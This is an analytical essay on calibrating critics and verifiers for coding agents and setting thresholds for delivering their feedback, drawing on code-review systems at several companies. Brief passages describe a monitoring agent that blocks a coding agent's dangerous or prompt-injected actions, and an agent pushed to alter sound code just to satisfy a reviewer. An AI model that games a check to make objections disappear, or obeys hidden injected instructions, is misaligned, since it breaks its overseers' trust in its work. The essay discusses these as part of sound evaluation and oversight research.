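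More training data also helped. A verifier trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

The final SWE-RM verifier had an ECE of 0.047 on Qwen3-Coder-Max, compared with 0.283 for an earlier verifier called SWE-Gym. Their AUCs were close, at 0.768 and 0.752, but selection with SWE-RM reached 74.6% success, compared with 65.4% for SWE-Gym. Better calibration alone cannot explain this gap, since selection depends only on the order of the scores. AUC compares runs across all tasks, so a verifier can do well by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks, even if it can't tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A filter with a good overall AUC can therefore still perform poorly within a single run.

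### Benchmark labels and real outcomes

A critic that is well calibrated on a benchmark can still fail in daily use. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied this with the OpenHands critic, which scores finished stretches of a coding agent's work. Benchmarks label each attempt by running tests. In real projects, the researchers judged success indirectly, by whether the project accepted the proposed change and by the share of the agent's lines that remained in the accepted version (code survival).

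Only about 4% of some 152,000 stretches of work had a survival label, so the researchers also trained some critics to predict 24 features of the interaction, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. Another model had annotated these features for every stretch. The table shows how well each critic ranked real outcomes.

| Training data | AUC for acceptance | AUC for code survival |
|---|---|---|
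| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 or 0.69 |

The critics trained on benchmark runs were no better than chance. Calibration could not have improved this much, because rescaling scores without changing their order leaves an AUC of 0.45 unchanged, and reversing the order would raise it only to 0.55. The benchmark critic also classed practically all the real work as successful, with 100% recall for surviving code and 54% precision.

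OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes that code survival is a stronger training signal than acceptance, citing 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for acceptance. The full results support this less clearly. The two numbers come from predicting different outcomes, and the gap almost vanishes without the 24 features. The 0.69 also comes from only one of three ways of using the survival labels, the one that counted work as successful only if every line survived. The evidence for training on real outcomes is much stronger than the evidence for choosing survival over acceptance.

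If the user turns on automatic revision, OpenHands applies two thresholds to this critic's scores, one for overall success and one for specific problems. When the critic gives any specific problem a probability above the second threshold, which is 75% by default, OpenHands prompts the agent to revise and includes the percentages in the message. Wang and colleagues' comparison of critics covers ranking, precision and recall, but not calibration, so a user cannot tell how often a problem rated at 75% is real.

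### Calibrating from remembered outcomes

Zeng and colleagues' experience bank (July 2026) improves calibration without fitting a curve. Each record pairs the critic's earlier confidence with a later judgement of the action, so the critic has access to cases in which it was confident and wrong. The bank starts empty and grows after each run, so the critic's scores can change during use.

On recorded web tasks with GPT-5.4, adding the bank of examples reduced the critic's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.318 to 0.176 and raised its AUC from 0.672 to 0.704. With only productive examples, the ECE was 0.241, so the examples of failed actions were an important part of the benefit. A model labels the examples, and its labels were nearly as useful as correct ones, which gave an ECE of 0.169. The gap was wider on phone apps, where the ECE was 0.183 with the model's labels and 0.154 with correct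 ones.

Zeng and colleagues also scored the same confidence estimates against two definitions of a productive action. Rule-based labels mostly required the action to match a reference solution or make measurable progress. A more permissive model judge also accepted exploration and alternative routes. These are the calibration errors with GPT-5.4.

| Score and labels | Recorded web tasks | Live web tasks | Phone apps | Command line |
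|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, rule-based | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.216 | 0.338 |
| Stated number, permissive | 0.418 | 0.188 | 0.091 | 0.266 |
| Experience bank, rule-based | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.183 | 0.254 |
| Experience bank, permissive | 0.076 | 0.199 | 0.057 | 0.225 |

On live web tasks, the critic's stated confidence has three times the error of the experience bank under one definition of correct feedback, and slightly less error under the other. Switching definitions changes the labels but not the confidence estimates, so a builder has to decide what counts as correct feedback before calibrating a critic. For example, the two definitions could easily give opposite labels to a complaint about an agent opening drawers in search of a clock.

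Lowering the calibration error does not make the feedback more reliable. When Zeng and colleagues kept only the half of the recorded web actions that the bank-assisted critic rated highest, the share that matched the reference rose from 19.4% to 28.8%. Better calibration would show a builder in advance that no threshold near this level can produce mostly correct actions.

### When one curve does not fit every case

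Process reward models are verifiers that score each step of a written solution, usually by estimating the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores were often too high, especially on hard problems and for weaker models.

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and binning typically failed when they were fitted on problems from MATH, a standard collection, and tested on harder competition problems from AIME, because they correct every score of 0.9 by the same amount, whatever the problem. The reward model also has no information about which model will finish the solution, which matters because a strong solver can recover from a position where a weak one cannot. Feedback to agents raises the same difficulty, since a critique that helps one agent may be useless to another.

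They instead retrained the last layer of the reward model for a particular solver. To get labels, they stopped solutions partway, had the solver finish each one several times, and counted how often it got the right answer. They then trained the layer to predict several quantiles of the chance of success. If the 10% quantile is accurate, the true chance exceeds it in about nine cases out of ten, which makes it a cautious estimate. The table gives the ECE of the original scores and of the retrained model's median prediction.

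| Solver | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of the AIME problems, so the 0.004 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always predicts failure would be almost perfectly calibrated. On MATH, the result for Qwen-2.5-7B depends on the measure, since a variant that gives every bin equal weight rose from 0.098 to 0.123.

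Park and colleagues then showed what overconfidence costs when a system acts on the numbers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - 0.99)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

rounded up. That is 2 attempts at $p = 0.9$, 7 at 0.5, and 44 at 0.1. With the original scores, the system made about one attempt per MATH problem and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8%. With calibrated scores it averaged about 41 attempts and solved 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached with a fixed 64. The original reward model chose among the attempts in both cases, so the difference came from the calibrated estimate of how many to make.

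*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) keeps its predicted quantiles in order, so a 10% estimate can never exceed a 50% one. For reward models that already ranked solutions reliably, this improved calibration substantially over the original scores and quantile regression. Calibration still depends on the score containing useful information.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

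Even a carefully calibrated score is an estimate from a limited sample, so a builder who needs at least 80% of delivered complaints to be right may prefer to test directly whether a score threshold meets that target. *Trust or Escalate* does this for judges, and the method also applies to complaints if the labels record whether each one was right.

The builder sets a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and a tolerated risk $\delta$ that the procedure fails. For each candidate threshold $\theta$, let $n$ be the number of labelled complaints that pass and $k$ the number of those that are wrong. The observed error rate is $k/n$, but the true rate could be higher. The method calculates the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

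$$\hat{R}^{+}(\theta) = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

$\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors among $n$ independent complaints, each wrong with probability $R$. The builder starts at a high threshold, where errors should be rarest, and lowers it step by step. The builder stops as soon as the upper bound exceeds $\alpha$ and uses the last threshold that passed as the filter.

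Here is an invented example with 200 labelled complaints, a maximum error rate of 20% and $\delta = 0.1$.

| Threshold | Complaints that pass | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 16% | Accept |
| 0.90 | 80 | 9 | 11.3% | 17% | Accept |
| 0.85 | 120 | 19 | 15.8% | 21% | Stop |
| 0.80 | 160 | 31 | 19.4% | 24% | Not tested |

The builder chooses 0.90. They would have chosen 0.80 if they had considered only the observed error rate. That setting delivers twice as many complaints but may well exceed the limit.

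Trying many thresholds usually raises the chance that one passes by luck. Testing them in a fixed order avoids this, because the procedure can end up with a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it tests, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor, but with a poor score, few complaints will pass before the error rate gets too high.

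The number of labels limits what the method can certify. With $\delta = 0.1$, certifying an error rate of at most 20% requires at least 11 labelled complaints that pass the threshold, all of them right. A limit of 10% requires 22, and 5% requires 45. If the first threshold is so high that too few labelled complaints pass, the procedure stops immediately and certifies nothing.

Jung and colleagues tested the method with 500 labelled examples, $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 random splits of the data. They also used a cascade of three judges, in which a cheap judge answers if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the question to a stronger one. If none of them is confident, the system gives no verdict. ChatArena is a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

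| How the threshold was chosen | TL;DR, coverage | TL;DR, runs reaching 90% agreement | ChatArena, coverage | ChatArena, runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no threshold | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, observed error rate only | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

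Setting the threshold equal to the target assumes perfect calibration, and on ChatArena this almost never met the target. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate met it about half the time, as expected for a rule that picks a threshold right at the limit. The tested thresholds met it in just over 90% of runs, consistent with their guarantee. Their coverage can't be compared directly with the other rows because the cascade used two additional judges.

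A stricter target greatly reduces coverage. On the summaries, *Trust or Escalate* reports coverage of 96.0% for a target of 70% agreement, 77.9% for 80%, 55.7% for 90% and 28.9% for 95%. For a critic, each discarded verdict could be a correct complaint that never reaches the agent.

The guarantee covers the average over all delivered feedback, so a filter with 90% precision overall could still be wrong half the time about a rare kind of mistake. The guarantee also applies only to what the labels measure. Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with human preferences, and a filter built on labels for correct verdicts would not guarantee that the attached advice is good.

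### Agents that change what the critic sees

Both calibration and the guarantee assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones, and the binomial bound requires independent examples from the same distribution that the filter will face. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on labelled answers from one set of chatbots and applying them to answers from others. Coverage fell slightly, but the target still held in more than 90% of runs.

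The assumption is even less likely to hold for agents. Steps from one run share a task and a history, so 500 complaints from 50 runs contain less information than 500 from separate runs. Giving the agent feedback also changes what it does next, and therefore what the critic sees.

Suppose a builder collects labels by running a critic without showing its complaints to the agent. Of the 100 complaints above the threshold, 90 are right, but 60 of those are repeats, made because the agent kept making mistakes that nobody had pointed out. Once the filter goes live, the agent corrects each mistake after the first complaint, and the 60 repeats disappear. If the ten false alarms remain, 30 of 40 complaints are right. Precision has fallen from 90% to 75%, even though the critic is no worse, because the agent has fixed the errors that were easiest to detect.

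Collecting labels from runs with the filter on, or sampling one complaint per run, would reduce this problem. But any change to the threshold, the critic or the agent can shift the distribution again.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, drop the assumption and adjust the threshold during use. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that bound error rates without assuming the data follow a particular distribution. Their system answers questions or replies "I don't know", and learns only from whether the user approves of each answer it gives.

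The system keeps a weight for every threshold on a fine grid, picks a threshold at random according to the weights, and lowers the weights of thresholds that lead to errors or needless silence. It can use one reaction to update many weights. For example, if a user rejects an answer that scored 0.85, the system can update the weight of every threshold up to 0.85, because each would have let that answer through. It learns less when it withholds an answer, because nobody judges that answer.

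Let $\alpha$ again be the maximum error rate. Lee and colleagues show that the number of errors beyond the allowed $\alpha T$ after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. The bound on the average excess per round therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound holds even if the questions depend on everything the system has done before, as an agent's next steps depend on earlier feedback.

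Their experiments cover question answering and dialogue, not critics of agents. A filter would also need a reliable judgement of each complaint soon after delivering it. The bound is on the long-run average, so it allows many errors early on. The method's measure of efficiency compares the chosen thresholds with the best fixed threshold on the same sequence of cases, but an agent that reacts to complaints would have faced different cases under a different threshold.

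## Choosing the threshold: false alarms against lost corrections

A calibrated score gives the chance that a complaint is right. The right threshold for delivering the complaint depends on how much a correct complaint helps the agent and how much a false alarm hurts it. A 60% chance may be high enough for an agent that loses little by following bad advice, but too low for one that throws away its recent work whenever the critic objects.

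### The break-even point

Let $b$ be the benefit of delivering a right complaint and $h$ the harm of delivering a false alarm, both compared with withholding the complaint. If the complaint is right with probability $p$, the expected gain from delivering it is

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,h$$

The gain is zero or more when

$$p \ge \frac{h}{b+h}$$

Suppose a correct complaint raises the agent's chance of finishing its task by 20 percentage points and a false alarm lowers it by 5. Delivering a complaint then helps on average if its probability of being correct is above 5/25, or 0.2, so even a complaint that is probably wrong can be worth delivering. If the two numbers were swapped, the threshold would be 0.8. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. Harm and benefit both depend on how the agent reacts to feedback, so one critic may need different thresholds for different agents.

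The rule is a version of Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, declining has a loss of $c$ and a right answer has no loss, the system should answer only when its answer has a probability above $1-c$ of being right.

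Withholding a complaint corresponds to declining. Relative to delivering a right complaint, withholding loses $b$ and delivering a false alarm loses $b+h$. Dividing both losses by $b+h$ makes the loss from a false alarm 1 and the loss from withholding $c = b/(b+h)$. The threshold $1-c$ is then $h/(b+h)$, as before.

The 2020 paper also points out that the exact probability is unnecessary. With $c = 0.2$, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. A filter therefore only needs scores that fall on the correct side of its threshold. For example, if a critic gives a score of 0.99 to complaints that are right 90% of the time, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still makes the correct decision about them.

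### An example with 200 complaints

Suppose a builder runs a critic on practice tasks and finds that 120 of its 200 complaints were right. The table shows what the agent would receive at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Right complaints | False alarms | Precision | Share of right complaints kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 120 | 80 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 105 | 40 | 72% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 10 | 89% | 67% |
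| 0.95 | 30 | 1 | 97% | 25% |

Let $b = 1$. The net benefit is then the number of right complaints delivered minus $h$ times the number of false alarms.

| Threshold | $h = 0.25$ | $h = 0.5$ | $h = 1$ | $h = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 77.5 | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 29.75 | 29.5 | 29 | 28 |
| *Threshold from the rule* | *0.20* | *0.33* | *0.50* | *0.67* |

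When a false alarm does twice as much harm as a correct complaint does good, the best of these settings is 0.8. When it does half as much harm, 0.5 is best. When it does a quarter as much, all three filters are worse for the agent than no filter. The strictest filter has the highest precision but is never the best in the table. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 removes nine false alarms but also 50 correct complaints, so it helps only if each false alarm does more than 5.6 times as much harm as a correct complaint does good.

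At $h = 1$, the rule gives a threshold of 0.5, but 0.8 does better. Sorting the complaints by score shows why.

| Score | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 25 | 30 | 45% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 0.95 or more | 30 | 1 | 97% |

Complaints scored between 0.5 and 0.8 should be right more than half the time, but they are right only 45% of the time. Delivering them adds 25 right complaints and 30 false alarms, for a net loss of 5. The rule is sound, but the threshold is in the wrong place because the scores are miscalibrated. The builder could recalibrate the scores, which would move most of this group below 0.5, or compare the net benefit of several thresholds on labelled complaints, which doesn't require calibrated scores.

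Overall precision would not have revealed the problem, because high-scoring complaints pull up the average. At a threshold of 0.5, 72% of the delivered complaints are right, well above the break-even rate of 50%, but where the threshold should go depends on the complaints just above it. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which tests filters on model-written code changes, uses the same gap between the threshold and the average. If scores are well calibrated, everything that passes has at least the threshold's probability of being right, so the threshold is a lower bound on precision.

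A limit on the average error rate, like the one Jung and colleagues' method guarantees, can therefore let through complaints that do net harm. In the example, a filter at 0.5 has an error rate of 28% on the 200 complaints, so it would satisfy a 30% limit. Such a limit suits someone who needs a guarantee about delivered feedback, but someone who wants the agent to finish more tasks should apply the break-even rule to the complaints near the threshold.

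A builder doesn't need a precise value of $h$. In this example, having no filter is best when $h$ is below 0.375, a threshold of 0.5 is best from there to 0.83, and 0.8 is best from 0.83 to 5.6. A builder who knows only that a false alarm does between one and five times as much harm as a right complaint does good can therefore choose 0.8. The small number of labels may create more doubt. With 55 complaints scored between 0.5 and 0.8, the 95% margin of error on the share that were right (45%) is about 13 points, so real data like these could not establish that 0.8 beats 0.5 at $h = 1$.

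### The cost of checking a comment

Much of the practical evidence about thresholds comes from code review, in which someone other than the author comments on a proposed change, or pull request, before it becomes part of the program. Many companies now have a model write these comments, which a person usually reads.

Reading takes time even when the comment is right. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, account for this in the formula they give for OpenAI's code reviewer. If $S$ is the cost saved by catching a real problem, $V$ the cost of checking the comment, and $F$ the damage from a false alarm, the expected value of a comment is

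$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Setting this to zero and solving for $p$ gives the threshold

$$p \ge \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

This is the earlier rule with $b = S - V$ and $h = F + V$, because the reader spends $V$ checking a comment whether it is right or wrong. With $S = 10$ and $F = 2$, the threshold is 0.17 if $V = 0$, 0.25 if $V = 1$, and 0.5 if $V = 4$.

When checking a comment is more trouble than the problem it points out, the threshold is above 1, so the comment isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook.

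Checking a comment can take a long time. In a talk on the same system (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*), Trębacz described several review comments that looked wrong at first and turned out to be right only after an hour of investigation. A reader who gave up after ten minutes would have wasted that time and would probably have recorded a correct comment as a false alarm.

### How code-review tools choose

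OpenAI's earlier critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that the company trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial objections. Their system searched over 28 samples for each piece of code and chose the critique with the highest value of

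$$r + \lambda n$$

Here $r$ is the score from a reward model trained to predict human ratings, $n$ is the number of passages the critique objects to, and $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight on $n$. An extra objection is worth including if it lowers $r$ by less than $\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ has much the same effect as lowering a filter's threshold. The four values of $\lambda$ tested produced critiques with between two and five objections on average.

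These experiments traced the trade-off, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on it was best. The critiques were meant to help contractors rate ChatGPT's answers, and those ratings would be used to train later models. To measure how much a correct objection helped and how much a wrong one hurt, the researchers would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately at each setting, which was too expensive.

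The contractors also filtered the feedback themselves, often deleting the critic's comments before submitting a review. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. A careful human reader reduces the harm of a false alarm, so the threshold can be lower when such a person reads the critic's comments.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange for higher precision in the reviewer released with the Codex coding agent, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. In the formula, $F$ includes both the time wasted on a false alarm and the reduced chance that the reader will act on the next comment, even if it is correct.

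Their reviewer follows written instructions from developers instead of a single numerical cut-off. These can range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting everything it finds. Authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. The rate is 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex. These figures don't measure precision, because an author may postpone fixing a real problem or make an unnecessary change to satisfy a mistaken comment.

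In Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, five reviewers examine a pull request from different angles, such as likely bugs, the history of the code and the project's written rules. The plugin gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and posts only those that score 80 or higher, though users can change this threshold.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 80 would suit users who consider a false alarm four times as harmful as a correct comment is useful, since 4/(1+4) is 0.8. Anthropic gives no calibration figures for the plugin's scores, so this ratio can only help judge whether 80 is plausible for a given project.

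Anthropic later introduced a managed review service that does much of its filtering through verification. According to the service's documentation, also titled *Code Review*, several agents look for different kinds of problem, and a further step checks each candidate against how the code behaves. The service then removes duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them for people to read. A project can require stronger evidence in an instruction file, for example by requiring that any claim about behaviour cite a specific line of code.

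Checking costs far more than scoring. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

### Moving the threshold or improving the evidence

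Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better evidence can reduce both. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied reviewers that decide whether a coding agent's patch solves the intended problem. On 154 runs by GPT-5.4, giving the reviewers unchecked structured evidence led them to catch more defective patches but also reject more sound ones, as a lower threshold for complaining would have done.

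The researchers then gave six reviewers the official test results. On 122 new runs, five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer sound patches, and two of them classified every run correctly. These results set an upper bound on what checking can achieve, because the official tests define correctness in the study and a reviewer in daily use would not have them. Guo and colleagues consider the main remaining obstacle to be producing equally reliable checks without those tests.

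OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code. Trębacz and colleagues also found that even a small amount of computation was enough to find a large share of the serious problems that developers had already confirmed, and that more computation mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. A builder dissatisfied with every available threshold may therefore do better to give the critic more context, tools or computation.

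### One threshold or several

A single threshold is right only if the harm from a false alarm, the harm from a lost correction and the meaning of a score are the same for every complaint. Code-review tools often vary the threshold. At Uber, a second model prompt scores each comment, and the threshold depends on which specialised reviewer wrote it, the programming language and the type of problem. Uber sets these thresholds from developers' feedback and its own evaluations (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025, *uReview*). The system also suppresses whole categories that developers have rarely found useful, such as comments on style.

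Separate thresholds, like separate calibration curves, can correct for a critic that is more overconfident about some kinds of problem than others, if there are enough labelled comments of each kind. They can also reflect how useful each kind of comment is. If developers gain little from comments on style, the benefit $b$ is small, so the break-even point is high even when the scores are accurate.

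Severity is another reason to vary the threshold. DoorDash, a delivery company with its own code reviewer, built a benchmark that gives a critical finding a weight of 4, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. DoorDash uses these weights to grade reviewers, but they can also serve as the benefits in the break-even rule. If the harm from any false alarm equals the benefit of a medium finding, the thresholds are as follows.

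| Severity | Benefit $b$ | Threshold with $h = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0.20 |
| High | 2 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.67 |

One of the best reviewers in DoorDash's tests was right about all its critical findings, 94.2% of its medium ones and 65.3% of its low-severity ones. On these assumptions, delivering its low-severity findings does slightly more harm than good on average, while the others are well worth delivering. Dropping only low-severity findings with poor scores would lose much less value than raising the threshold for all findings.

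Atlassian, a software company, trained a small classifier to predict whether a code-review comment would lead the code's author to change the line in question, then set the threshold through A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. The company reports that the filter raised the share of comments followed by such a change to 40–45% without much reducing the number of comments. Across more than 1,900 of the company's repositories, *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) measured rates of 38.7% for the model's comments and 44.45% for those written by people.

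With an A/B test, the builder doesn't have to estimate $b$ and $h$, but the test must measure the right outcome. If Atlassian had measured only the share of comments that led to a change, the best-scoring threshold would probably have been very high, leaving only a few almost certain comments. In the 200-complaint example, maximising precision selects a threshold of 0.95 and loses three-quarters of the correct complaints. Keeping the number of comments about the same prevents this.

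Atlassian's classifier reads only the text of the comment, so it cannot check whether the comment is right about the code. It learns which kinds of comment developers tend to act on. When Atlassian extended the reviewer from a limited set of repositories to all of them, the share of comments that developers acted on dropped from about 40% to 33%. It recovered after the company retrained the classifier on about 53,000 comments instead of 10,000. A threshold that worked on one group of projects therefore let through too many unhelpful comments on others.

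For GitHub, the choice is mainly whether to comment at all. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* presents silence as preferable to noise, and GitHub's reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews. That may well suit developers, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many of those reviews were of code with no problems.

### When an agent reads the comments

Most of these choices assume a human reader who gets annoyed, loses trust and has limited time. In *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine*, Bond and Ketkar (2026) describe how coding agents differed from people once Uber had connected its reviewer to both. An agent will work through 100 trivial comments that would frustrate an engineer. But comments for agents need to be more accurate, because an agent may change its code in response to a bad one, ask for another review and then have to undo the change.

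The formula can represent both effects. Checking a comment takes an agent only some computation, so $V$ is small. The damage from a false alarm, $F$, may be larger because the agent acts on the comment without an experienced engineer's scepticism. Here are some invented values for a trivial comment and a serious one.

| Comment and reader | Saved ($S$) | Checking ($V$) | False alarm ($F$) | Threshold |
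|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, person | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Never worth posting |
| Trivial, agent | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Serious, person | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Serious, agent | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.34 |

When an agent reads the comments instead of a person, trivial comments become worth delivering and the threshold for serious ones nearly doubles. The size of these changes depends entirely on the invented numbers, but their directions follow from Bond and Ketkar's account. A threshold tuned on developers' reactions could therefore be too strict for trivial comments and too permissive for serious ones when used for an agent.

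Anthropic's managed review service posts its findings as pull request comments for people to read, and the findings never block the change. Claude Code also has a local review command with an option to apply the findings directly to the user's files. The command reports only the highest-confidence findings at lower effort levels, while higher levels cover more and include less certain findings.

The threshold should be higher when unnecessary changes are harder to undo. Combining a high effort level with automatic fixes sends uncertain findings straight to an agent, which can make sense if mistakes are easy to reverse. But when the review runs in the background, Claude Code's rewind command cannot undo the resulting edits, and the user has to restore the files with git.

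OpenHands also has a bot that reviews pull requests. By default people read its comments, but *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes an option to send them to an agent instead. The agent fixes whatever the automated checks have flagged and resubmits its work until everything passes. A developer can dismiss a false alarm, but an agent told to continue until the reviewer has no objections has a strong incentive to change sound code.

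### When a missed error costs more

Some systems should accept many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitive automated checks acceptable when training a coding model, because the checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible and no developer has to read the results. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they depend less on guesses about what the author intended. The researchers warn against using the same verifier for training and for reviews that developers read, since a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive check may learn to write overly cautious code.

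The case for a low threshold is even stronger when the critic reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. If allowing a dangerous action is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the critic should block any action with more than a 1/101 (about 1%) chance of being dangerous. OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, uses a separate agent to approve or deny a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of test actions that went dangerously beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those prompted by malicious instructions hidden in the coding agent's input, while approving about 99% of real requests.

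### Corrections that the usual figures leave out

Companies' published figures on their reviewers mostly describe comments that reached someone. Anthropic, for example, reports that less than 1% of findings are marked incorrect. That rate could be low because nearly all the findings are right, because engineers seldom mark the wrong ones, or both. Bond and Ketkar report that only about 10% of comments at Uber get any feedback. If engineers elsewhere responded at the same rate, 1% marked incorrect would be 10% of the rated comments.

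Even a perfectly measured error rate would not show how many corrections the filter had discarded. A filter could reach an error rate of zero by delivering a single complaint that was certain to be right. In the 200-complaint example, a threshold of 0.95 gives an error rate of 3% among the 31 delivered complaints, but it also discards 90 correct ones, which nobody could tell from the delivered complaints alone.

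The definitions of precision and recall can also hide lost corrections. Wang and Smith evaluated the OpenHands bot over six months and more than 1,000 reviews. They define its precision as the share of its suggestions that end up in the final code, and they count a pull request on which it makes no suggestions as having perfect precision. They report that the bot is approaching the precision of human reviewers by this measure.

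Counting a silent review as 100% precise makes sense when there is nothing to fix, but it rewards any filter that makes the bot quieter. Suppose the bot comments on 60 of 100 pull requests, and developers adopt half its suggestions on each. Its average precision is 70%, because the 40 silent reviews count as 100%. If a filter deletes all comments on 20 of those 60 pull requests, chosen at random, average precision rises to 80%, even though the remaining comments are no better.

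Wang and Smith define recall as the bot's share of all adopted suggestions from the bot and people. A value above 0.5 means that the bot contributed more than the human reviewers. If a filter withholds a correct suggestion and no person makes the same point, the suggestion never reaches the final code, so it does not count as missed. This recall is useful for comparing the bot's contribution with people's, but it cannot measure the share of real mistakes that the bot reports.

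DoorDash built its benchmark because data from daily use shows only whether code authors accepted the comments they saw, not which bugs the reviewer missed or when it was right to stay silent. The benchmark replays 105 past pull requests through different reviewers and combines the real problems that any of them found. In most of the set-ups, one model looks for suspicious code and another investigates it. The table compares three of these set-ups, with precision and recall weighted by severity.

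| Scout and reviewer | Real findings | False findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5 medium | 246 | 39 | 92.2% | 18.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 537 | 132 | 89.2% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (in production) | 504 | 107 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

The first two differ by only three points of precision, but the first misses more than four-fifths of the known problems by weight, compared with about a third for the second. A team that monitored only the comments its developers received would not see those misses and might prefer the first. By count, the second delivers 291 more real findings and 93 more false ones, so the first is better only if a false finding does more than about three times as much harm as a real one does good. These recall figures are probably too high, because the total excludes problems that none of the reviewers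 found.

DoorDash also found that engineers often misjudged the comments, accepting weak claims and overlooking valid ones. The company therefore compared their labels with a model's and re-examined the disagreements by hand.

A system can also lose a correction after the critic has found the problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At one effort setting, the Haiku model approved 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews described the defect. The model may have treated the affected behaviour as not required by the problem description, but the study did not test this. A filter that forwards only rejections would withhold all 16 descriptions, and a confidence score on the verdict would not recover them.

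Some apparent false alarms in the same study are debatable. Nine concerned patches that had the same defect as the official fix. The labels treated those patches as correct, so a complaint about the defect counted as a false alarm. Raising the threshold to eliminate such complaints would discard accurate observations about the code.

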